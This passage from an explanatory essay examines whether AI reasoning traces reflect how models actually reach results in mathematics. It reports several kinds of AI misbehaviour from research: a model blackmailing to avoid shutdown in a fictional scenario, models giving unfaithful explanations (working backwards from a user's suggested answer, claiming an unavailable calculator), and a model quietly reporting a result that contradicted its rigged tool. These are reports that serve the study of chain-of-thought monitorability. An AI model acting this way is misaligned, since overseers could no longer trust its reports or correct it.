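3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered eight yes-or-no questions about each of those steps, to find any that were clearly illogical and that the trace never acknowledged as such. The researchers then reviewed the flagged responses by hand.

One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers a, b and c. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for n = 1. It then tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any n from 2 upwards. The trace contains no such examination. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but a proof must rule out every larger n. For n of 3 or more, a, b and c must all be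 even, so halving them gives a smaller solution. Repeating this would require halving positive whole numbers forever, which is impossible. For n = 2, a, b and c must all be divisible by 3, and the same argument works by dividing by 3 instead.

If the trace were faithful, the model would have drawn a conclusion about infinitely many cases from a single failed trial. Yet the same model judged that step invalid in a new conversation. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that something other than the written argument produced the answer. It could have been a guess that only the simplest case works, or a calculation the model did not write down. But models may just be better at checking arguments than at writing them, in which case the step was an ordinary mistake and the trace is an accurate record of it.

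Arcuschin and colleagues also found shortcuts on the 2024 exam, which took place after the models' training data ended, so memory of published solutions does not explain all of them. They confirmed 14 of the 17 cases flagged on that exam by hand. The shortcuts tended to recur on the same problems. When the researchers asked for new responses to problems with a confirmed shortcut, 65% of the responses contained one, compared with 18.8% overall. Reasoning models took shortcuts less often than ordinary models, by about 17 percentage points.

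The experiment graded only final answers, whereas every step of a research proof has to be checked. A leap like the one above would not pass a referee's review or a check in Lean, but it could easily appear in the trace preceding the proof. A model might settle on a construction for reasons it never wrote down, and then work out a valid argument. The proof would be sound, but the trace would still give the wrong reason for trying the construction. In the unit distance trace, the decisive passage openly marks its leap with the words "Suppose optimistically", provided that the model wrote those words and not the rewriter.

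### Why a long proof needs written text

The main argument for trusting traces on hard problems is that a model cannot do a long proof in its head. It goes as follows:

1. To generate a token, a model passes information through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can build on the layers below it, so only a limited number of steps that depend on one another fit into one pass.
2. A long proof needs far more dependent steps than that.
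3. Once the model has written an intermediate result, it can read that result back in at the first layer and continue from there.
4. The text of a successful search must therefore carry some of the intermediate results.

Filler text, such as a row of dots, does not remove this limit. The dots let a model do more computation in parallel, but they are the same whatever the model has computed, so they don't carry any result back to the first layer. This may be why filler helps with some tasks but still falls short of written reasoning.

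Experiments on difficulty support the argument. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), which analysed earlier studies, found that written reasoning helps substantially only on mathematical, logical and algorithmic problems, which involve long chains of dependent steps. Results from Boppana et al. and from Jia and Mu also show that models rely more on their written reasoning as questions get harder. *Reading Between the Dots* cites related work arguing that models struggle to hide what they are doing from a reader when a task requires written reasoning.

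But the argument only shows that the model needed some of the text, not which part, and perhaps only ten pages of a hundred-page trace. The argument is also strongest for the pages that readers find least puzzling, such as those that work out the details of a tower of number fields, which takes many dependent steps. Thinking of number fields in the first place may take only one step, because a model could link two areas of mathematics in a single pass. The key idea may therefore be the part of a discovery that a model could most easily reach without writing anything down first.

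*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) also objects that higher accuracy alone does not show how written reasoning helped a model. The gain may come from what the text says, from the extra computation, or from internal states that the text helps to organise.

### Irrelevant text that still helps

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether the content of a trace matters. They trained small models from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. In the normal training data, each maze was followed by a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm, working on that maze, and then by the correct path. In the swapped data, the trace came from a different maze, but the path was still the correct one for the maze given. A program could check every step of the traces that the trained models generated.

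Models trained without traces solved 10.0% of new mazes of the same type. Those trained on correct traces solved 79.9%, and those trained on swapped traces solved 83.3%. The swapped-trace model relied on producing a trace, since accuracy was far lower without one. But none of its traces was a valid search of the maze it was given, so none accurately described how it found the path.

This seriously weakens the claim that text can help a model only through its literal meaning. It weakens the argument about long proofs less, because finding a path through a small maze may not require many steps that depend on earlier ones. If a model can do most of the work in parallel, an irrelevant trace could act as filler.

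In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used a task in which they could control the number of steps. They trained models to solve artificial word problems in which each quantity depends on others. The training problems had up to 15 operations. The table shows their results alongside those from the mazes.

| Test | Correct training traces | Swapped training traces | Baseline |
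|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes of the training type | 79.9% | 83.3% | 10.0%, with no trace |
| Word problems, up to 15 operations | 100.0% | 81.7% | About 15%, always answering zero |
| Word problems, exactly 15 operations | 98.8% | 19.9% | About 15% |
| Word problems, 23 operations | 58.0% | 17.4% | About 15% |

Models trained on swapped traces still solved nearly every word problem with up to four operations, but their accuracy fell to 30% at eleven operations and to about the level of guessing at 23. As the argument from dependent steps predicts, the text has to be about the problem being solved when that problem is long.

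The written trace does not have to be correct for the answer to be right. When Puduppully and colleagues lightly scrambled the training traces, accuracy on 23-operation problems was 60.1%, no worse than with clean traces, although none of the generated traces passed the checks. Even when models were trained only on valid traces, 31.6% of their correct answers on the hardest problems came with an invalid trace. More than half of those invalid traces had correct grammar and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities, so a reader skimming for mistakes would probably have missed the error.

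Puduppully and colleagues caution that an invalid trace does not show that the model did no useful reasoning, and they did not measure whether the traces recorded the internal computation. Their models were also tiny and trained on a single artificial task. A large model is trained on a great deal of human mathematics, in which words have their usual meanings, so it is less likely to use them to mean something else.

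Later training could still loosen the connection between a model's trace and its answer. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers without checking the trace. When Valmeekam and colleagues did this with one of their maze models, its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1% on the type of maze it had trained on, but the share of its correct answers that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. If a company rewards a model for complete proofs, the proofs have to be valid, but the pages of searching before them don't have to be valid to earn the reward.

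### Testing one line of a trace

The tests so far show whether a model relies on its text in general. A mathematician who reads a trace usually wants to know about one sentence. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed a way to measure this by resampling, which means having the model continue from a chosen point many times. They worked with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten competition-style problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each sentence S in a trace, they did the following:

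1. They kept everything up to and including S and had the model continue to an answer 100 times.
2. They removed S, kept everything before it, and had the model continue another 100 times, writing something of its own in place of S.
3. They discarded the continuations in which the replacement meant much the same as S.
4. They compared the answers from the two groups. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if both groups give the same mix of answers and grows as the mixes differ.

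In one problem the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first calculated 20, allowing four binary digits for each of the five hexadecimal digits. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. At sentence 13 the model switched to a plan to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and its chance of answering correctly rose sharply. Stopping the model at that point and requiring an answer would not reveal the sentence's effect, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

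Across the 20 traces, sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt influenced the answer more than sentences that carried out calculations. Once a trace includes a plan to convert to decimal, for example, the arithmetic follows almost automatically. This gives some hope that a trace can show the turning points of a discovery.

The decisive line in the unit distance trace would be a good candidate. On page 39, just before the model takes up a fixed prime in fields of growing degree for the third time, it remarks that α divided by its conjugate has length 1 in every embedding. Suppose OpenAI had the model continue 200 times from just after that remark and 200 times from just before it, with a different sentence in its place, and counted the complete proofs. The numbers here are invented:

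| Continuations | Runs | Proofs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the remark | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Without the remark | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| Without it at first, but the same idea appears later | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Without it, and the idea never appears | 170 | 3 | 1.8% |

The remark raises the success rate by 24 percentage points. With 200 runs in each group, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The divergence is about 0.18. If the success rate without the remark had been 28%, the divergence would have been only about 0.001, and the remark would have done little more than describe an approach the model was going to take anyway.

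A model often writes a deleted idea again later, a problem that Macar and colleagues studied. The lower half of the table accounts for this. Nine of the twelve proofs without the original remark came from runs in which the idea returned. Comparing 30% with the 1.8% for runs in which the idea never appears therefore gives a better estimate of how much the idea mattered than comparing 30% with 6%. The estimate is still imperfect because those runs may differ in other ways, such as having taken a hopeless direction. Macar and colleagues resample each time a deleted idea returns and count how many attempts it takes to remove it.

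Researchers placed four models in a fictional scenario where the models could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Some traces contained sentences about self-preservation, which look like an obvious motive. These sentences were the easiest to eliminate, and removing them barely changed how often the models chose blackmail (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that set out a plan had more influence.

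Even if the remark about length 1 had a large effect, it might have helped only by bringing the model back to number fields, and not for the reason it gives. To check this, researchers could replace it with a sentence that returns to the fixed prime but gives no reason. If the success rate stayed at 30%, the stated reason did little. If it fell to 6%, the mathematics in the remark probably removed the obstacle, as the trace suggests. The replacement should be a sentence the model would plausibly write itself, because Macar and colleagues found that sentences written by people or copied from other traces usually had small effects, while those sampled from the model at that point had much larger ones.

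Such a test would take about 1,200 hours of computation for a single line if each of 400 continuations ran for about three hours, the average for OpenAI's October results. Even 400 continuations would be too few to measure anything if the model finds the proof only once in 500 attempts. A test with shorter continuations could count how often the model reaches the next important idea within a few pages, since Bogdan and colleagues also measured how sentences influence later sentences. Both tests start from the middle of an existing trace, so neither would show how often the model gets that far when it starts from the prompt.

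### From short questions to research

The traces in these experiments are very short by research standards. They averaged four sentences in Lanham and colleagues' work and 144 sentences, or about 4,200 tokens, in Bogdan and colleagues'. By the lowest estimate, the average result in OpenAI's October release took more than 200 times as many tokens as the latter. The models tested are also smaller or older than those now proving theorems.

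The finding most likely to carry over is that models depend more on their text as problems get harder. It appears in several experiments with different designs, and the limit on dependent steps is a reason to expect it. A model is very unlikely to be able to produce the unit distance proof without any written working.

Results about answers that a model settles early need more care when applied to proofs. A model can hold the right answer to a four-option question from the start, but it cannot hold a whole proof in the same way. It can still lean towards a conclusion. When asked whether the unit distance conjecture is true, for example, the model may have favoured "no" long before the trace gives a reason. Researchers could test this by stopping the raw trace after each page and asking the model whether the conjecture is true and how to prove its answer. If "no" became the usual answer on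 page 5, later attempts to prove the conjecture would look less like an open-minded search.

Tests on single sentences may underestimate how much an idea matters in a long trace. Deleting the idea of a fixed prime from page 8 of the unit distance trace would probably have changed little, because the model could have generated it again at many later points. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty even in traces of 144 sentences, where several routes can lead to the same later step. In research-length traces, it makes more sense to remove an idea everywhere it appears than to remove one sentence.

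It is less clear whether longer traces describe methods more faithfully. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) includes a test that uses mathematics problems with only a few possible solutions. Experts list the possible routes, and another model reads the trace and tries to identify which one the first model used. Across all 24 of its test environments, OpenAI found that most leading models were fairly easy to monitor in this way, and that longer reasoning made them easier to monitor. This gives some reason for optimism about research traces. But a new proof has no list of known routes to compare with, and Puduppully and colleagues found that the link between correct answers and valid traces weakened on problems harder than those in training, as research problems are.

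Deliberately disguising their reasoning seems harder for models than carelessly leaving something out. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time with instructions about its reasoning, such as to discuss a genetics problem without writing "chromosome".

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that anyone using traces as evidence of reasoning test whether the traces represent how the model reached its answer, and report the result. A company could do this for one landmark proof by choosing a few turning points in the raw trace and publishing the model's success rates with and without them. Even then, as *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out, evidence that a model relies on its text does not show that it wrote down everything it computed. The trace can include a line the proof needs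 but omit the model's reason for writing it.

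## Comparing the trace with the computation inside the model

Resampling can show that a sentence in a trace affects the outcome, but it cannot reveal a reason that the model never wrote down. To look for one, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading the text so far and writing the next token. Each layer of the model produces a long list of them for each token. If a trace gives a reason for a step, researchers can look for activations that correspond to that reason, then alter them and see whether the step changes.

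Anyone with the exact text and the model's weights (the numbers set by training) can recompute the activations later, so nobody has to save them while the model is working. This kind of inspection needs the raw trace, because a rewritten trace contains different words, which produce different activations.

### Features and attribution graphs

Single neurons are hard to interpret because each one usually responds to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore built a partial substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. The substitute replaces the neurons with 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages in which it is active.

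An attribution graph maps how these features led to one particular token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in a companion paper. Researchers start from the token and calculate how strongly each active feature contributed to it and to the other features. They delete the weak contributions, then group similar features by hand.

For example, Haiku correctly answers "Austin" when it has to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for capitals to produce Austin. The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

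The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues changed the features in the real model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

### How the model adds, and how it says it adds

Asked for 36 + 59 in one word, Haiku outputs 95. According to the graph, it does two calculations in parallel. One is a rough estimate, in which features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 lead to a sum near 92. The other finds the exact last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

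When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. Nothing in the graph corresponds to this method. Lindsey and colleagues' explanation is that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while its method of adding emerged as training adjusted the weights.

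They tested the last-digit calculation on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active when the model predicts the citation's year. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the model has to add 36 to 1959 to get 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the feature determines only the last digit. This is good evidence of what the feature does, but weaker evidence that the model never carries a 1, because the graph is incomplete and the citation is a different task from the one the model explained.

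The explanation describes a valid way to add and leads to the right answer, so a teacher would have no reason to doubt it. Similarly, a mathematician might check every step of a model's explanation of a proof and find it correct, although the model had reached the result in another way. The risk is greatest when the model has no record of its reasoning to consult. Haiku had written only "95" before the researchers asked for an explanation, and Claude would have no record if someone asked it in a new conversation how it found the Jacobian counterexample. OpenAI's August narrations should be at less risk, since the model that wrote them could draw on reasoning traces.

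### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In the addition example, the model gave its explanation after the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also studied working that the model wrote before its answer, in three calculations:

- **The square root of 0.64.** The model wrote that it took the square root of 64, and the graph confirms that it did.
- **The cosine of 23423.** This is too hard for the model to calculate directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph contains no sign of a real calculation.
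- **The same cosine with a suggested answer.** The model had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user said that they had worked out the result by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4.

In the last case, the graph shows that the model worked backward from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, although its text presents 0.8 as the cosine and derives the answer from it. The true cosine is about 0.755, which happens to round to 0.8, so a reader who checked that step to one decimal place would have found no error.

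Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. They suppressed the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5, and each time the model became less likely to write 0.8. They also changed the answer the user suggested, and the model's working for the cosine then consistently arrived at the new answer. In the square-root problem, a wrong suggestion led to some second-guessing, but the model still calculated that the square root of 64 is 8.

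A raw trace is better evidence than a memoir partly because the model wrote it before reaching the answer. The cosine example shows that this advantage disappears if the model already has an answer to aim for. That answer might come from the user, from a paper the model remembers, or from a guess the model made early on and then wrote steps to reach.

Working backwards is a legitimate way to find a valid proof. The only problem is that the trace presents the steps in the wrong order. For the unit distance problem, the neutral prompt shows that the user didn't supply a target, but the model may still have guessed early on that the conjecture was false.

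### Detecting an early decision

An attribution graph explains one token, so to follow a whole trace, researchers more often use a probe, a small program trained to predict something from a model's activations. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses one of the simplest kinds. It records a model's activations on many yes-or-no questions just before the model starts its written reasoning. It then averages the activations for the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", does the same for "no", and subtracts one average from the other. The probe measures how closely the activations for a new question point in the direction of that difference. If this predicts the model's answer better than chance, the activations contained some information about the answer before the written reasoning began.

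*MicroLens* (2026) describes a case in which the answer itself was readable that early. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, was asked about a capital city and had to work out the country from a landmark. "Canberra" was the top-ranked word in the activations at the question mark, long before the model wrote "Australia" in its reasoning.

Forced-answer tests by Boppana and colleagues also found early answers on easy questions. The researchers trained a more elaborate probe that combines activations from across the trace. In 215 of 522 general-knowledge traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the eventual answer was at least 90% from the first step to the last. In one of these traces, about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in the answer did not change.

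On harder questions, the probe and a reader of the text became more accurate at much closer rates, as had been the case with the forced answers and the reader. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the probe's rate and the reader's was 0.417 on general knowledge but only 0.012 on graduate-level science. For GPT-OSS, it fell from 0.435 to 0.227.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied models whose weights anyone can download, on tasks that included competition mathematics. To find where a model settled on its final answer, they cut each trace after every sentence and made the model answer at that point. They excluded problems that the model could solve without written reasoning. Across four sets of problems, Gemma 4 typically settled after 13–23% of the trace and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Confidence usually rose suddenly. For gpt-oss-20b, the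 largest rise at a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

Scalena and colleagues then trained probes to find this point from the activations alone. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the probes located it to within two sentences in 92% of gpt-oss-20b's traces, 98% of Qwen3-14B's and 62% of Gemma's. They identified the exact sentence in only 27%, 4% and 15% of traces, respectively.

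To check that the text before the model settled on its answer mattered more than the text after, the researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to harder competition problems. Altering 20% of the numbers before that point left the answer unchanged in 61% of traces, compared with 95% when they altered numbers after it. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the model saw only the damaged text up to that point in the first test but still had the whole undamaged beginning in the second. Even so, the result suggests that a long stretch of checking at the end of a trace may do little to determine the answer.

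There is no general rule about when a model settles on an answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that small Qwen models could rarely answer school arithmetic problems correctly after only the first written step, and that accuracy rose gradually with further steps. On the same set of problems, *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that steps had little influence on the answer after about 85% of the trace.

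A successful probe may also be detecting something other than a decision. Just before a model writes a word, its activations have to contain the information needed to write it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two possibilities with puzzles in which a model considers several candidates before choosing one. They looked at the token just before the model first named a candidate that it would later reject. One probe tried to predict the candidate about to appear, and another the final answer:

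| What the probe predicted | Accuracy | Accuracy without any real signal |
|---|---|---|
| The next candidate that the model would name | 96.6% | 23.4% |
| The model's final answer | 22.1% | 18.6% |

The final answer became easy to predict only just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. The probe's accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer and 85.7% one token before. A researcher who tested only the later position might have concluded that the probe had found a decision.

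Han and colleagues tested a different model, Qwen3-8B, on general-knowledge questions and found the opposite, that the final answer was easier to predict than the next candidate. They also used a different probe and different positions in the text, so they cannot say what reversed the result. Anyone who uses a probe on a new model should therefore check what it detects, but this work does not refute the findings of Boppana and colleagues or Scalena and colleagues.

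### What to look for in a mathematical discovery

OpenAI's documents about the unit distance proof contain no measurements of the model's internal activity. Such measurements, if the company made them, could help answer questions that the text leaves open.

**Was the key idea active before the model wrote it down?** Lindsey and colleagues studied a similar question in poetry. They gave Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit", so the planned word had shaped the words before it. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

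A mathematical idea may be active in the model for only a small part of the text. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested how well activations predict the next eight tokens of a reasoning trace and found little foresight, except on tasks whose solutions follow a regular pattern. Finding no sign of an idea in the activations a page before it appears does not show that the idea came from the written reasoning, because the model might have formed it silently a few words earlier.

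Other tools can detect steps that a model never writes down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces one called the Jacobian lens. For each word, the lens estimates how much a pattern of activity inside the model raises the chance that the model will output that word, now or later. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out any steps, the lens detected 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers.

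The same research tested whether models use such hidden steps. In one test, a model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing its internal activity for "spider" with that for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, similar swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

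The basic lens works only with single tokens, and no single token stands for the key idea in the unit distance proof, which is to use a fixed prime in fields of growing degree. An inspector would probably have to train a probe to distinguish passages that use this idea from other passages about number fields. The model first writes the idea on page 8, so activity just before page 39 could come from rereading it. To find where the idea originated, the inspector would need to look at activity before page 8.

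A more useful test for page 39 would examine the trace's stated reason for returning to the idea, which is the remark about length 1. If suppressing the features for that remark made the model drop the idea again, the trace would be right about why the third attempt succeeded. If the model still pursued the idea, something else had probably made it return.

**Was a remembered source active?** In one of Lindsey and colleagues' medical examples, the model had to suggest one more symptom to ask about for a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests. It suggested visual disturbances. The prompt didn't contain the word "preeclampsia", but features for that condition were active. When the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of a different condition.

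An inspector could search in the same way for a theorem that the trace has not yet named. In the unit distance trace, the model assumes on page 39 that the fields it needs exist, but it first mentions Hajir and Maire's theorems on page 47. If features for those theorems were already active on page 39, and suppressing those features stopped the model from making the assumption, the assumption would have come from recalling the theorems. This would support Victor Wang's view that the model used existing work, and show that the work contributed earlier than the trace suggests.

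But activity alone would not prove that the model used the theorem. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which the lens picked up "Spanish" both when the model continued a Spanish passage and when it had to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in Spanish.

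A lack of detected activity also doesn't prove that a model didn't use a piece of information. In another experiment, the model continued a text and broke its lines at about the right width, though the lens found no sign of the number of characters. Similarly, a model could use a method from a paper without any detectable thought of the paper. It would then be unclear whether the paper deserves credit, because the method might still have come from the model's training data.

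Natural language autoencoders look better suited to finding a source, because they describe activations in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's activations and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. A more accurate reconstruction implies that the description contains more information about the activations.

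The researchers used this method to study a misleading record of tool use. Claude Opus 4.6 had to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. Similarly, if a trace contains a literature search followed by a new idea, the idea may not have come from the search.

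However, these descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, the method's description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. A description of page 39 that mentioned towers of number fields would therefore deserve some trust. An inspector looking for a source would want specific names, such as Hajir and Maire, but the method might produce those names only because they fit the theme.

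**Did the model really consider the routes it abandoned?** The medical example shows how an alternative can be present in a model's computation. Features for the other condition were active alongside those for preeclampsia, and when the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model switched to the other condition.

Scalena and colleagues similarly found that, in mathematics, many of gpt-oss-20b's traces passed through points at which the model, if stopped, would have confidently given an answer that it later dropped. The average probability of these temporary answers was 0.69. Traces that contained them were about 688 tokens long, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. Separate attempts at the same problem tended to produce the same temporary answers, which suggests that they were not random additions to make the trace look thorough.

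Doubtful wording gives some indication of real uncertainty. In Boppana and colleagues' experiments with general-knowledge questions, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realization in 4.5% of steps, but in only 2.0% of steps when the probe's confidence was high throughout. This wording sometimes followed a shift in the probe's prediction and sometimes preceded it, and often there was no consistent relationship. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) found similar attribution graphs for "Wait" in several settings, including one in which a typo in the prompt seemed to have confused the model. A "Wait" in a trace is therefore weak evidence that the model had found a flaw in its argument.

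For the unit distance problem, a probe could show whether the model already leaned towards a disproof while it was trying to prove Erdős's conjecture, without anyone having to interrupt the trace to ask the model. Researchers would train the probe on other conjectures to predict whether a model will end up with a proof or a disproof. Even if the probe predicted a disproof throughout, the attempts at a proof could still have been useful, since they may show where to look for a counterexample.

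### What an inspection would miss

Outsiders cannot do any of this without the model's weights. Anthropic has released tools for making attribution graphs, but they work only with models whose weights are available. OpenAI and Anthropic could inspect their own models or allow others to do so under agreed conditions.

The length of the traces is another obstacle. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), an attribution graph takes a few seconds to compute for a very small Qwen model and a minute or two for one with 14 billion parameters, even when it includes only the 7,500 most influential features. The published unit distance trace contains roughly 106,000 tokens. At one minute per token, graphing the whole trace would take one machine 73 days. A raw trace of a million tokens, the lowest estimate for an average result in OpenAI's October release, would take almost two years,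 and the models that produced these results are probably far larger than the Qwen models. A company could spread the work over many machines, but people would still have to interpret the graphs. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) reduces the work by tracing only selected tokens and combining the results into one graph per sentence, but the choice of tokens then determines which parts of the reasoning go unexamined.

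The graphs are incomplete even for short prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Their graphs include "error nodes" for the part of the computation that the substitute model fails to reproduce, and nobody can interpret these nodes. The graphs also don't explain attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of the text. In the cosine example, they show how the model used the suggested answer but not why it attended to that answer. The same gap would be serious in a long mathematical trace. One of the main puzzles about page 39 is why the model returned to an idea it had rejected eleven pages earlier, and the answer may lie largely in attention.

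Inspectors also have a lot of freedom. They choose which layers and passages to examine, label the features they find, and decide which ones belong together. Someone who believes that the model invented its method could label a feature "towers of fields", while someone who suspects that the model recalled it could label the same feature "Hajir–Maire theorem". Choices that seem technical can matter just as much. When Boppana and colleagues changed how many steps they examined around each shift in the probe's prediction, or how large a shift had to be to count, the patterns changed substantially.

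One safeguard is to make these choices before seeing the results. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped their features before measuring the effects of changing them, and Han and colleagues set their thresholds before training their probes. Someone inspecting a mathematical discovery could also include decoys, such as theorems from the same field that have no role in the proof. As an invented example, suppose a method detects a source in 80% of test cases where the model is known to have used it. If the method also detects 60% of the decoys, the likelihood ratio for a detection is only 1.3, and detecting Hajir and Maire's theorem on page 39 would be very weak evidence that the model used it. The ratio would be 20 if the method detected 4% of the decoys.

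## Checking for earlier literature, tools and human help

Reading a model's activations requires its weights and a lot of expert labour. Some questions about outside help are easier to settle, because the software around a model can log when it searches the web, runs code or receives a message from a person, and anyone with the log can check.

Claims that a result is new, independent or autonomous need separate checks. A result is new if nobody had proved it before, independent if the model did not take the argument from someone else's work, and autonomous if people gave no mathematical help between the prompt and the answer. For example, a model may rediscover an old theorem independently, or solve an open problem autonomously by adapting a published method.

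| Claim | What a complete record would contain | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| New | Searches for earlier solutions, with dates, and the experts consulted | A solution in different vocabulary, or one that nobody thought worth publishing |
| Independent | Search queries, pages opened, files supplied, messages from other agents | Anything the model absorbed in training |
| Autonomous | Every prompt and later human message, the code run, the number of agents, all the attempts and who chose among them | Advice that people gave each other outside the logged system |

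A trace alone shows little about the literature, tools and human help behind a result. It consists of text the model generated, so even an unedited trace may not include text the model received, such as a web page it opened or a hint someone typed halfway through. If people pick the best of several attempts, the trace won't show it, because they choose after the trace has ended. If thousands of agents share the work, one agent's trace shows only a small part of it.

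In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck describes a more careful check. He gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a paper on gradient descent, a standard method of minimising a function, and asked it to improve a limit on the step size. The model raised the limit from 1/L to 1.5/L, where L measures how quickly the function's slope can change. A second version of the paper, already online, contained the best possible limit, 1.75/L. Bubeck inspected the reasoning traces and confirmed that the model had not searched the web. The traces could not rule out that it remembered the result from training, but its proof differed from the published one and the paper was too recent to be in its training data.

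### Ten Erdős problems that were already solved

In October 2025, a series of X posts by OpenAI researchers built up to the claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, all of which already had published solutions. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the first post was modest. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at the company, then posted about ten problems "listed as open" and partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil later replaced "listed as open" with "previously unsolved" and added that the problems had been open for decades.

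Thomas Bloom saw the mistake quickly because, as The Decoder reported, "open" on his website means only that he does not know of a solution. The researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted the error.

Reading the prompts would have been enough to prevent it. Bubeck and colleagues described them a month later. Each prompt gave the model a problem, as a link or a screenshot, and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress, so anyone who had read it would have expected references. The paper accordingly puts the ten solutions in a chapter on literature search. Bubeck and colleagues credit GPT-5 with a new idea for only one problem, number 848, which the researchers settled by combining that idea with earlier suggestions from three people on the website.

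Later retellings have softened the episode. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Google DeepMind, says OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had identified ten problems already resolved in the literature. This reads as if the correction had been the original claim.

The searches themselves were impressive, and they show how easily a published solution can go unnoticed. Christian Pommerenke had solved problem 1043 in 1961, in a brief aside between two theorems, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. The paper that solves problem 515 mentions neither Erdős nor his question. After October, Bloom, Terence Tao and others began to post failed AI searches on the website as well. Bubeck and colleagues call a failed search a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists.

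### How often a new result turns out to be old

In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, on the 700 Erdős problems then marked open. Aletheia returned 212 answers labelled potentially correct, and mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200. Of these, 137 were wrong, 50 were valid answers to a misreading of the question, and only 13 correctly answered the question Erdős intended.

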